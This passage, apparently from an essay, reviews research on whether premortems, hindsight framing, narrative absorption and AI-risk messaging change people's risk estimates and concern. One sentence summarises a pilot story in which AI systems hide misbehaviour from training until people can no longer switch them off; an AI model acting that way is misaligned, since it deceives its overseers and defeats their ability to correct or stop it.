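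The students who listed only cons were also looking for problems, so a focus on problems can't explain the whole difference. The rest could come from treating failure as certain or from looking back on it, because a premortem involves both. Veinott and colleagues credited both the certainty of failure and the search for reasons.

Another experiment suggests that looking back does not lower confidence by itself. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university, which gave everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined a future in which the plan had completely failed, others imagined one in which it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Imagining failure lowered confidence. The students who imagined success also looked back from the future, but their confidence did not differ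 significantly from the control group's. The groups were small, and none of them considered a possible failure without looking back.

Gallop and colleagues (2016) tested whether premortems help people find real risks. As Collins describes it, they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a proximity fuse, which goes off near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

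The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. The problem came from a real project, so the panel could also check the teams' lists against serious risks that the original planners had missed, and the premortem teams found more of those too. This supports Klein's claim about identifying correct reasons better than the study he cited does. But it doesn't show that the teams knew how *likely* the risks were, and a team that lists more risks of every kind will usually include more of the real ones.

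Workplace reports also focus on the number of risks. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility, and praised how well they brought out risks. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that each spent a year making a video game. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs.

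### Less confident or more accurate

Premortem researchers usually welcome a fall in confidence, because people tend to be overconfident about their plans. But lower confidence in a plan is much the same as a higher judged probability that it will fail, and critics of disaster stories might call that increase inflation.

Whether the fall makes estimates more accurate depends on where they start. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of success. A premortem that lowers a team's estimate from 85% to 65% makes it more accurate, but one that lowers another team's estimate from 60% to 40% makes it less accurate. Nobody knew the true chance that the students' flu plan would work, so the experiment couldn't show whether their estimates had become more or less accurate.

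Planners also differ from readers. A team that has spent months on a project has an incentive to believe it will succeed, and a premortem lets its members voice their doubts. Most readers of a story about an AI disaster have no such project. Some may be too complacent and others already too alarmed, and a story that assumes disaster could raise both groups' estimates of the risk.

Premortems can also distort people's explanations. In *Problems with Premortems*, Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer report four studies with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and gave reasons for it, while others imagined a good result, considered the outcome without assuming it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

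The premortem lowered people's confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result. It also made them more likely to explain the outcome by things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than by their own skill or effort. The groups were about equally likely to act to improve their results. If the same happens with larger projects, a software supplier that imagines causing the blackout of 2031 might list many outside causes, such as storms and careless customers, and say little about its own testing.

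### How people picture the past and the future

A past setting might change what people picture, even if it doesn't change probability estimates directly. Kane and colleagues asked 56 students to describe three homeless people. Half imagined having met them in the past year, and half imagined meeting them in the next. The people in the future meetings were more alike, averaging 4.38 on a seven-point scale of similarity to one another, compared with 3.64 for past meetings. They also seemed closer to an "average" homeless person.

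Kane and colleagues found the same pattern when 73 people described ordering pizza. In another experiment, people drew past or future holidays, and strangers who didn't know which were which judged the future holidays to be more typical. The researchers think people picture future events from general knowledge of what such events are like, but recall odd details that really happened when they think about past ones.

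Writing as a historian might therefore encourage an author to include the odd details that make an event seem real, such as a report that nobody opened until April. Such details could raise readers' probability estimates, if Wakslak and Trope are right about concrete thinking, or lower them, as Sloman and colleagues' unusual examples did. But Kane and colleagues asked their participants about familiar events, which people can remember experiencing, so the results may not apply to an event that nobody has experienced, such as a blackout in 2031.

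People also seem to react less strongly to a past event than to a future one equally far away. Leaf Van Boven, one of Kane's co-authors, reached this conclusion in a review of the research with Eugene Caruso and Sam Maglio, according to CU Boulder's *Hindsight may be 20/20, but people feel more strongly about the future*. Someone about to give a presentation may be very nervous, for example, but the feeling fades soon afterwards. Other work that Kane and colleagues cite found that people judge future wrongdoing more harshly than past wrongdoing, and see future behaviour as more intentional.

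If readers respond to fiction in the same way, looking back could make them worry less about a disaster even as its certain ending makes them think it more likely. A reader of the blackout history might think a blackout more likely but fear it less than someone who read that the lights *will* go out in Lisbon. Little research has tested this directly, because psychologists have rarely varied the tense of the scenarios they give people. Van Boven says researchers have been "sort of haphazard" about tense and may have missed large effects.

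## Whether absorption in fiction changes beliefs about risk

A reader caught up in the blackout history may not notice its tense, because they are picturing the dark streets of Lisbon and hoping somebody will open the engineer's report. Many psychologists think this kind of absorption, which they call transportation, is how stories persuade people. If so, a gripping story about a disaster could raise readers' estimates of the risk more than a dull one with the same facts. But most of the evidence concerns attitudes, and few experiments have measured how probable absorbed readers think an event is.

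### How transportation is supposed to work

The best-known account is by the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), they took the metaphor of transportation from Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home and comes back somewhat changed.

An absorbed reader may argue less with the story. Green and Brock draw on Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and must make an effort to disbelieve it. A reader busy following a plot is unlikely to make that effort. Vivid scenes may also feel like direct experience, which can shape attitudes strongly. Readers who grow fond of a character may be more influenced by what that character believes or suffers.

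The first two processes could easily affect judged probability. A reader who isn't arguing with the story may accept an unlikely step, and one who has almost lived through a blackout through the story may find it easy to imagine another. Fondness for the people of Lisbon seems more likely to increase worry than to change judged probability.

Green and Brock measure transportation with a questionnaire. After finishing a story, readers rate 15 statements on a seven-point scale, which gives a total between 15 and 105. The statements cover whether they could picture the events, let their minds wander, or wanted to know the ending, and how vividly they saw each character. In one test, 38 students read either a story about a murder or a version in which a clown blowing bubbles replaces the murder. The average score was 74 for the murder version and 62 for the clown version.

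### A murder at the mall

"Murder at the Mall" is a true account adapted from Sherwin Nuland's *How We Die*. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death while she is at a shopping mall with her older sister. Green and Brock gave the story to students in three experiments and then asked about beliefs that it implies but never states.

In two questions, Green and Brock came close to asking for a probability. They asked how often somebody is stabbed to death in the United States, with eight answers from every ten minutes to every month, and how likely a fatal stabbing was at an Ohio mall, with eight answers from once every 50 years to once a week. They combined the answers into a score, with higher numbers meaning more frequent stabbings, and compared the more absorbed half of the students with the less absorbed half.

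| Experiment | Students | More absorbed | Less absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 11.35 | 10.26 |
| 2 | 69 | 11.12 | 10.22 |
| 3 | 274 | 11.56 | 10.78 |

The gaps are about half a step on each question, but each step is large. If the eight answers were evenly spaced, each step up would make stabbings about three times as frequent. The more absorbed students would then have judged stabbings to be one and a half to two times as common as the less absorbed students did.

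Everyone read the same story, so different facts can't explain the gap. But Green and Brock did not choose who became absorbed, and people who already thought the world was violent may have found the story more gripping. To check this, they asked another 50 students about their beliefs several weeks before the reading. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became, and more absorbed students changed their minds more. However, the changes they report are in beliefs about psychiatric patients and whether the world is just, not how often stabbings happen. All the students in the three main experiments read the murder story, so the experiments also can't show whether it raised their estimates above those of people who hadn't read it.

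Green and Brock tried to control absorption by varying their instructions. They told some students to immerse themselves like an actor preparing for a role, and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade reader. With the murder story, the instructions made little difference. Several students in the second group said they got so caught up in the story that they couldn't look for difficult words.

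The instructions worked better in a fourth experiment, with 258 students and a milder story. In the story, a boy and his dog are starving on an ice floe, and each resists the urge to kill the other until a pilot rescues them. Students looking for difficult words averaged 59 on the transportation scale, compared with 64 for those who read normally. They also agreed less with the beliefs the story implies, averaging 4.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.86. Students who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50.

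This is evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs. However, the students looking for difficult words remembered slightly less of the story, and adjusting for memory weakened the result. The beliefs were also about loyalty and friendship, such as whether people should sacrifice their lives for a best friend. Green and Brock asked about the frequency of stabbings only in the experiments where they had failed to control absorption.

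They also looked for signs that absorbed readers argue less with a story. In the second experiment, students went back through the murder story and circled anything that rang false. The less absorbed half drew 10.5 circles on average, and the more absorbed half drew 4.1. That fits the theory, but noticing mistakes may also make it hard to stay absorbed. The same doubt applies to *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, in which 152 students read about a gay man at a college fraternity reunion, and the more absorbed ones found the story more realistic.

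The idea that affection for characters changes beliefs had less support. Absorbed readers liked Katie and her sister more, but their affection helped explain only one of their beliefs, that crime doesn't pay.

### Fact, fiction or dream

Wells thought readers would discount a story because they know somebody made it up. Green and Brock tested a similar idea by telling some students that the murder story was a newspaper report and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream, presented at a conference on dreams.

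The label made no difference to how absorbed the students were, and almost none to what they believed afterwards. Among students in the first experiment who remembered the label correctly, those who thought the story was fiction judged stabbings to be *more* frequent. In the second experiment, nonfiction had more effect than fiction on two other beliefs. These differences did not form a consistent pattern.

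About a third of the students in the first three experiments got the story's fact-or-fiction label wrong or didn't know it, even though it appeared on every page in two of those experiments. The most common mistake was to think the fictional version was true. Green and Brock suggest that these students remembered the story so vividly that they took it for a real event. In the fourth experiment, students had to mark whether the story was fact or fiction before they started, and nearly all of them remembered the label, but it still had no effect on their beliefs.

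*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined the results of many experiments on stories. Its comparisons of fiction with nonfiction were mixed, so a fiction label doesn't reliably protect readers from being persuaded by a story, although it may sometimes help.

These results suggest that an ending can affect beliefs even when readers know it was invented. But people know that murders happen even if a particular account is fictional, so they might discount a story set in 2031 more than the students discounted a made-up murder.

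### Stories compared with plain facts

Direct replications of the murder experiments are hard to find, so the best check on them is the wider research. Braddock and Dillard found a correlation of 0.17, across 7,376 people, between reading, hearing or watching a story and holding beliefs that matched it. The correlation with matching attitudes was 0.19. If the groups are equal in size, a correlation of 0.17 means that the average person who received the story agreed with it more than about 63% of those who didn't.

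*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), the newest meta-analysis, covers films, television and radio and combines 77 experimental comparisons involving 24,380 people in total. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations and attitudes by 0.28. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) Across all outcomes, the effects averaged 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, which used more natural settings, and the field result could easily be due to chance. Someone half-watching a disaster film at home may be affected much less than a student in a laboratory.

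All of these figures compare people given a story with people given no relevant message, so they include the effect of any facts people learned from the story. To find out whether the story form adds anything, researchers have to compare the story with a plain text on the same subject. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that did this, nearly all of them about health.

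Just after exposure, stories changed attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than plain texts did, and intentions by 0.16 more. For beliefs, the difference was 0.02, and the data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage for stories to an advantage of about 0.17. Another meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, links statistical evidence in health campaigns with beliefs and attitudes, and narrative evidence with intentions. Rahmani and colleagues also compared stories with plain messages in 14 experiments and found no significant difference for any type of outcome.

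On average, stories don't clearly change beliefs more than plain texts do, which counts against the idea that stories in general inflate judged probability. But "beliefs" in these reviews include more than estimates of probability. A story might teach people no more about a disease than a leaflet does and still make them think they are more likely to catch it.

The medium may matter too. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* covered 25 studies of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It found that audio and video stories had a significant effect but printed stories, the form most AI scenarios take, did not.

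Even where stories have an advantage, transportation may explain little of it. In Oschatz and Marker's analysis, it accounted for about 0.01 of the immediate advantage of 0.14 across all outcomes. They warn that this part of the analysis rests on few studies and note that earlier reviews, including one by Tom van Laer and colleagues in 2014, found transportation to be a robust mechanism.

### Whether the effect lasts or grows

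People usually finish a warning story long before they vote on a policy or answer a survey about the risk. In 2007, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter suggested that a story's influence may grow during that time, an increase psychologists call a sleeper effect. This may happen because absorbed readers keep thinking about the story for days, or because they remember its events but forget that they are fictional.

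Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories over plain texts lasted but did not grow. It averaged 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 at follow-ups an average of two months later. The advantage shrank by 0.002 with each additional day before the follow-up. Over two months that would add up to 0.12, which is most of the advantage, although Oschatz and Marker call the rate close to zero. Their comparison also does not show how much people remember, because the effects of stories and plain texts could be fading at the same rate.

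Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 in measurements taken straight after a story and 0.20 in later ones. The small gap between these averages is an unreliable measure of fading, because the early and late measurements often came from different experiments. The effect declined in almost every experiment that measured it at both times. A warning story can therefore still influence people weeks later, but there is little sign that its influence usually grows.

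### Films about nuclear war and killer robots

Lawson (2026) reports in *The Day After 2* that about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. President Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had helped to change his views on nuclear war. He didn't necessarily come to think war was more probable, since a film about the aftermath mainly shows how terrible a war would be.

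Films about robots have caused a similar argument. Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human deciding to kill, call them "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether science fiction has this effect in a 2018 survey experiment, which they describe in Good Authority.

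Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. This reminder had no significant effect on people's views overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots".

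People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. The films may have caused the greater opposition, but keen viewers of science fiction probably differ from other people in many ways. A quick reminder is also a much weaker test than showing someone a film. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons.

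The survey measured opposition to the weapons, not how likely people thought it was that robots would turn on their makers.

Dystopian fiction can also change political attitudes. In the three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), it made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It did not reduce their trust in politics, though many people had assumed it would. These findings, too, concern attitudes rather than estimates of how likely a dystopia is.

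### When a scenario becomes evidence

A scenario might also raise probability estimates among people who have never read it. Sean Lawson, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, argues this in response to an October 2026 report by the news site Axios. According to the report, AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The companies expected such an event within six to twelve months and were hurrying to educate members of Congress.

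Lawson argues that news media treat a scenario like this "as evidence of threat". Reporters learn that serious people are worried, and present that as a reason for everyone else to worry. He thinks American debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years. In the early 1990s, the research organisation RAND turned "the day after" into a planning method. A 1996 RAND study described a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

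A rehearsal is weak evidence that a disaster is coming. Hospitals practise for fires they don't expect, and a sensible AI company would practise for a cyberattack even if it thought the chance was only 5%. Lawson himself thinks planning for an uncertain future is important.

The companies' expectation of an attack within a year deserves some weight because it is a forecast by people who know a great deal about the technology. Readers may still discount it because, as Lawson argues, such stories can serve the interests of the companies that tell them. The old scenarios are also a limited guide, since the attackers in them didn't have today's AI systems. Lawson's argument is about how the media present scenarios, and he doesn't measure how much that presentation changes anyone's estimate of the danger.

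### The As-If Machine

Most warning stories are about strangers, but *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people help to write a story about themselves. Its system, also called the As-If Machine, first asks about a person's life, then writes the opening of a story in which some event disrupts that life. The person continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. The system runs on GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model far less capable than the best current ones.

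The first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, was about cuts to science funding. Participants imagined needing a medical specialist and learning that the wait was 14 months because the government had reduced grants for training specialists. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, a third of the participants spent six or seven minutes writing with the system about the event. Another third read a vignette, a short text on the same issue written by an expert, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

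Ashkinaze and colleagues then measured attitudes to policy and psychological closeness, which is how close a risk feels to a person's own life. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the group who wrote about the event scored than each of the other groups.

| Compared with | Closeness, science funding | Closeness, satellites | Attitudes, science funding | Attitudes, satellites |
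|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by almost the same amount for both topics, but attitudes changed much more for satellites. An effect of 0.54 means that the average person who wrote about the attack supported satellite security more strongly than about 70% of those who read the vignette. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In that experiment, the attitudes of people already familiar with the issue barely changed.

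None of these main outcomes is a judgment of probability, although in the theory behind the experiments unlikely events are psychologically distant, like events far away in time or space. The questions about closeness included whether people could imagine the effects of an attack and whether satellite security felt relevant to their lives. The questions about attitudes covered government spending, voting and the importance of satellite security.

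Some of the change in attitudes may be justified. About a third of the positive comments on the satellite story mentioned everyday services that depend on satellites, personal reliance on them or a vulnerability the commenter hadn't noticed. Many of these comments were about card and phone payments. A person who learns that a satellite attack could stop them buying food has a good reason to support more protection, even if they think an attack is no more likely than before, because it would do more damage than they had thought.

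### Closeness or absorption

Ashkinaze and colleagues designed the system to encourage transportation through a personal story, a plausible beginning and a clear chain of causes. To test whether transportation explained the change in attitudes, they combined both experiments and compared the 1,265 people who had either written with the system or read a vignette.

Closeness explained more of the change in attitudes than transportation did. The system's effect through closeness alone was 0.15, and another 0.05 came through closeness making people more absorbed. The effect through transportation alone was close to zero. Together, these routes accounted for 59% of the system's effect on attitudes. People seem to have changed their views mainly because the issue felt relevant to their lives, rather than because they were absorbed in a story.

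This analysis doesn't prove that closeness caused the change. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned people to write or read, but they couldn't assign anyone to feel close to a risk. They also measured closeness and attitudes at the same time, so people who already supported satellite security may have described it as more relevant. Another influence could have raised both, although only a fairly strong one would explain away the link.

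Closeness and transportation also overlap. In their questionnaire, Green and Brock ask readers whether they could picture the events and whether the events are relevant to their everyday lives, which is much like asking whether a risk feels close. The model is also based on the assumption that closeness leads to absorption. If absorption instead makes a story's events feel close, some of the effect attributed to closeness in the model is due to absorption.

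Some participants doubted the events they had written about. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The 14-month wait in the other experiment helped some people imagine the effect of funding cuts but gave others a specific claim to reject. Complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, yet attitudes changed more there. So a story can strengthen support for a policy even when many people find parts of it hard to believe.

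Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the system to make an invented risk feel personally relevant to a chosen audience. People who write with the system at least know that they are helping to make up the story, and in these experiments they knew the general scenario in advance. But an operator would still choose the disaster that everyone writes about, and could decide not to tell them the scenario beforehand.

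## Experiments with readers of AI risk material

Some researchers who study warnings about AI have asked people how probable they think a risk is, which Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't do in their tests of the As-If Machine. These researchers have tested headlines, arguments, essays, short stories and a public talk. But no published experiment appears to compare an AI disaster told in hindsight with a forecast of the same disaster, or to measure how reading *AI 2027* changes people's estimates.

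### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three studies with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. They were not stories and did not look back from the future.

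People who saw the headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, where the increase of 0.31 points was not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

These ratings are not quite probabilities, because the question asked how likely it was that AI would cause each problem *or be capable of causing it*. A person can think AI capable of destroying humanity but very unlikely to do so. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the answers might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

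Only the likelihood ratings could show whether alarming headlines raise judged probability, but the main text reports the headlines' effect on those ratings for immediate harms alone. The effect was 0.36 on a ten-point scale in the second study and 0.07 in the third, and neither was significant after correction. In the third study, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equally serious if they happened, so they could distinguish likelihood from impact when the survey asked about both.

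### Arguments, counterarguments and sliders

In four informal polls described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked roughly 570 Americans to estimate the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Participants then read one of eleven short texts, none of them a story, and answered again. Ten of the texts argued for taking the risk seriously, and the eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

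In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer twice, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate for the ten real arguments rose by about 1.3%, which apparently means percentage points. The eleventh text, about music, was among the three least effective at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. Since they rated it above most of the real arguments, some of the change in estimates after those arguments is probably noise.

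The first poll had gone the other way, with 21 people lowering their estimates, seven raising them and 12 leaving them unchanged. Many of those who lowered theirs said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Each argument in that poll came with a list of counterarguments. When Grace and Young removed the lists, estimates rose overall. The first poll was small, and they didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, but the reversal is striking. Retrospective stories rarely include counterarguments, and adding a few lines of objections after the story might undo much of its effect on readers' estimates, even if the objections were weak.

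How people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5% to 25%. The people with buttons gave much lower probabilities before they had read anything. Young suspected that buttons for "under 1%" and "1% to 5%" made small numbers seem more acceptable. The people with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. The response format alone could therefore change how much alarm or persuasion a study reports.

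The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, which surprised AI Impacts because campaigners use it so often. A commenter pointed out that the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while the participants' own average was 24%. A warning can therefore give readers good reason to lower their estimates, as when someone who starts at 24% learns that experts say 5%.

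### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found a bigger change. The event was a talk and a debate rather than a story told from the future. Its subject was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

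Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The average probability they gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. There was no control group, and people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to a similar question. The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably pushed the numbers up. Some of the audience may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll.

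The averages are also rough because people chose among seven ranges, and the analysis counted each answer as the middle of its range. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved from 50% to 70%.

The increase was largest among people who knew least about the subject:

- a little prior familiarity (15 people): up 12 points
- moderate familiarity (31 people): up 10 points
- a great deal (32 people): up 3 points
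- self-described experts (10 people): down 4 points

The newcomers started with estimates similar to those of the better-informed people but ended above them. Defenders of vivid warnings could say that the newcomers were catching up on arguments the others already knew, but in that case they should have ended closer to the others. The result fits overshooting better than correction. This evidence is thin, though, because only two of the ten experts changed their answers, and people who call themselves experts may have their own reasons to resist a persuasive speaker.

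### Single victims and extra detail

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, by Ward and colleagues, comes closest to testing the effect of stories about AI. They wrote short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each risk had one version about a single victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. They measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after each person read one story. They did not ask participants to estimate probabilities, and they describe no comparison group that read nothing.

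Concern rose after both kinds of story, and rose more when the story had a single victim. The extra effect was small, with a coefficient of 0.06 on the measure of concern. Vividness accounted for 0.04 of it, and the remainder was not statistically significant. Readers rated the vividness themselves, so those already moved by a story may have called it vivid for that reason.

The most compelling story in the study was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from news reports, so it is the one most like the blackout history. But its topic also differed from theirs, so we can't tell whether the future setting made it more compelling. Ward and colleagues also warn that stories can be too vivid, and they think the television series *Chernobyl* may have been too vivid about nuclear power.

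Adding detail without a victim had less effect. *What concerns people about AI?*, a report by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an experiment in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI risks. Half saw only a one-sentence definition of each risk, and the other half also saw a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text described a billion AIs working together, each smarter than any human. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not significant. Most participants already knew something about AI and were fairly concerned at the start, and people who read about 16 risks in a row may stop paying attention. The descriptions also weren't stories, and participants rated their concern rather than the probability of each risk.

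A pilot study by Noah Wilson did include a longer story, which moves forward in the present tense. In it, AI companies train away visible misbehaviour over several years until AI systems run everything and people can no longer switch them off. Wilson gave 25 people the story and 75 people one of three explanatory texts, then asked how the reading had changed their concern. The story scored highest, at 1.88 points compared with 1.24 for the weakest text, but the differences between texts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179). A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. Participants did not estimate probabilities, and all four texts were alarming.

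### A scenario for experts, and a change of wording

AI experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and randomly assigned each person one of four short passages, none of which was a history written from the future. Field chose one, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future. Two others were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy. The fourth, from *WIRED*, served as a baseline because it didn't mention existential risk.

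The experts in Field's study rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effects. One reader dismissed a passage as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Field did not measure whether the passages changed the experts' "P(doom)", an informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

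Only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly divided. With groups that small, a study is likely to detect a difference in average ratings only if it is at least roughly a full point on the five-point scale. *Situational Awareness* could have had a moderate effect that Field was unlikely to detect.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording on many more readers. It gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half read versions with humanlike language, in which the models "think" and "make decisions", and half read the same content in more mechanical terms. For almost every question, the results favoured little or no difference between the two versions.

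Another 97 people read excerpts from three real articles on catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. It was unclear whether they worried more about humans losing control, perhaps partly because the survey used different statements about control before and after the reading. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

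That conclusion offers writers of retrospective stories only limited reassurance. If calling a machine a thinker barely changes what readers believe, changing who narrates a disaster might not either. But the humanlike wording did not change the facts, while a retrospective story presents a possible disaster as something that happened. Fischhoff's students reacted strongly to that sort of change.

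### One scenario, 42 readers

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a tiny pilot, comes closest to a proper test because it used a scenario, a randomly chosen comparison group and a question about probability. The scenario is written in the present tense and casts the reader as the US president. China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and advisers unanimously recommend an immediate military strike. The 42 participants all came from a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers. About half read the scenario and decided whether to attack. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next century.

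People who had read about the crisis thought cooperation was *more* likely. They put the chance of an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons at 48%, compared with 39% in the other group, and the chance of a joint pause in AI development at 19%, compared with 13%. Perhaps they thought such an obvious danger would push governments into talks, much as Wood hopes a warning will help to prevent the disaster it describes. The combined result only just reached significance (p = 0.04), and with about 20 people in each group it may not replicate. The pilot included no questions about catastrophe, so its readers might also have thought war more likely.

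An experiment on AI 2027 would need far more people. Suppose readers' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an invented but realistic figure. Researchers would then need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.4-point difference, the size of the rise at Harvard. They would need about 5,800 in each group to detect a 1.3-point difference, the average rise in the main AI Impacts poll. Many investors read and reacted to the Citrini memo, a real retrospective story, but no comparison group read a plain forecast instead.

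### Concern and probability

Most of these studies measured concern, or something close to it. Treating a rise in concern as a rise in judged probability can be a mistake, as a set of surveys from April 2023 shows. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x risk in the news* describes how seven groups of 50 Americans each read or watched a different news item about AI and extinction. Before and after, participants estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

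| News item | Rise in concern | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News video | 0.7 | about 8 points |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 1.3 | about 4 points |
| *Time* article by Yudkowsky | 1.3 | 11 points |

The Fox News video raised concern the least of the seven items, but it raised probability twice as much as the first *Time* article did. The two *Time* articles raised concern equally but raised probability by very different amounts. With 50 people per item and no control group, some of these differences will be due to chance. The video's median probability also hardly moved, so a few people with very large increases may have produced most of its 8-point rise. Still, the items ranked differently by rise in concern than by rise in probability.

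People can also become more concerned about a risk without changing their forecast. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 US adults different timelines for AI development. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change their estimates of when job losses would happen.

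This can be reasonable, because worry depends on the stakes as well as the probability. The opposite can happen too. Someone who goes from 1% to 2% has doubled their estimate, but might well tick the lowest box on a ten-point scale both times.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them, while jobs and children worked best. Their willingness to act doesn't show how probable they judged extinction to be, since they may have thought it improbable, or likely but too vast to do anything about.

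The next table compares the main results. None of the studies varied whether the narrator looked back from the future.

| Study | Story? | Compared with | What people rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | No | No headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.25 to +0.28 |
| Ward and colleagues | Yes | Stories with statistics | Concern | +0.06 |
| Travis M. | No | Short definitions | Concern (0 to 4) | +0.14, not significant |
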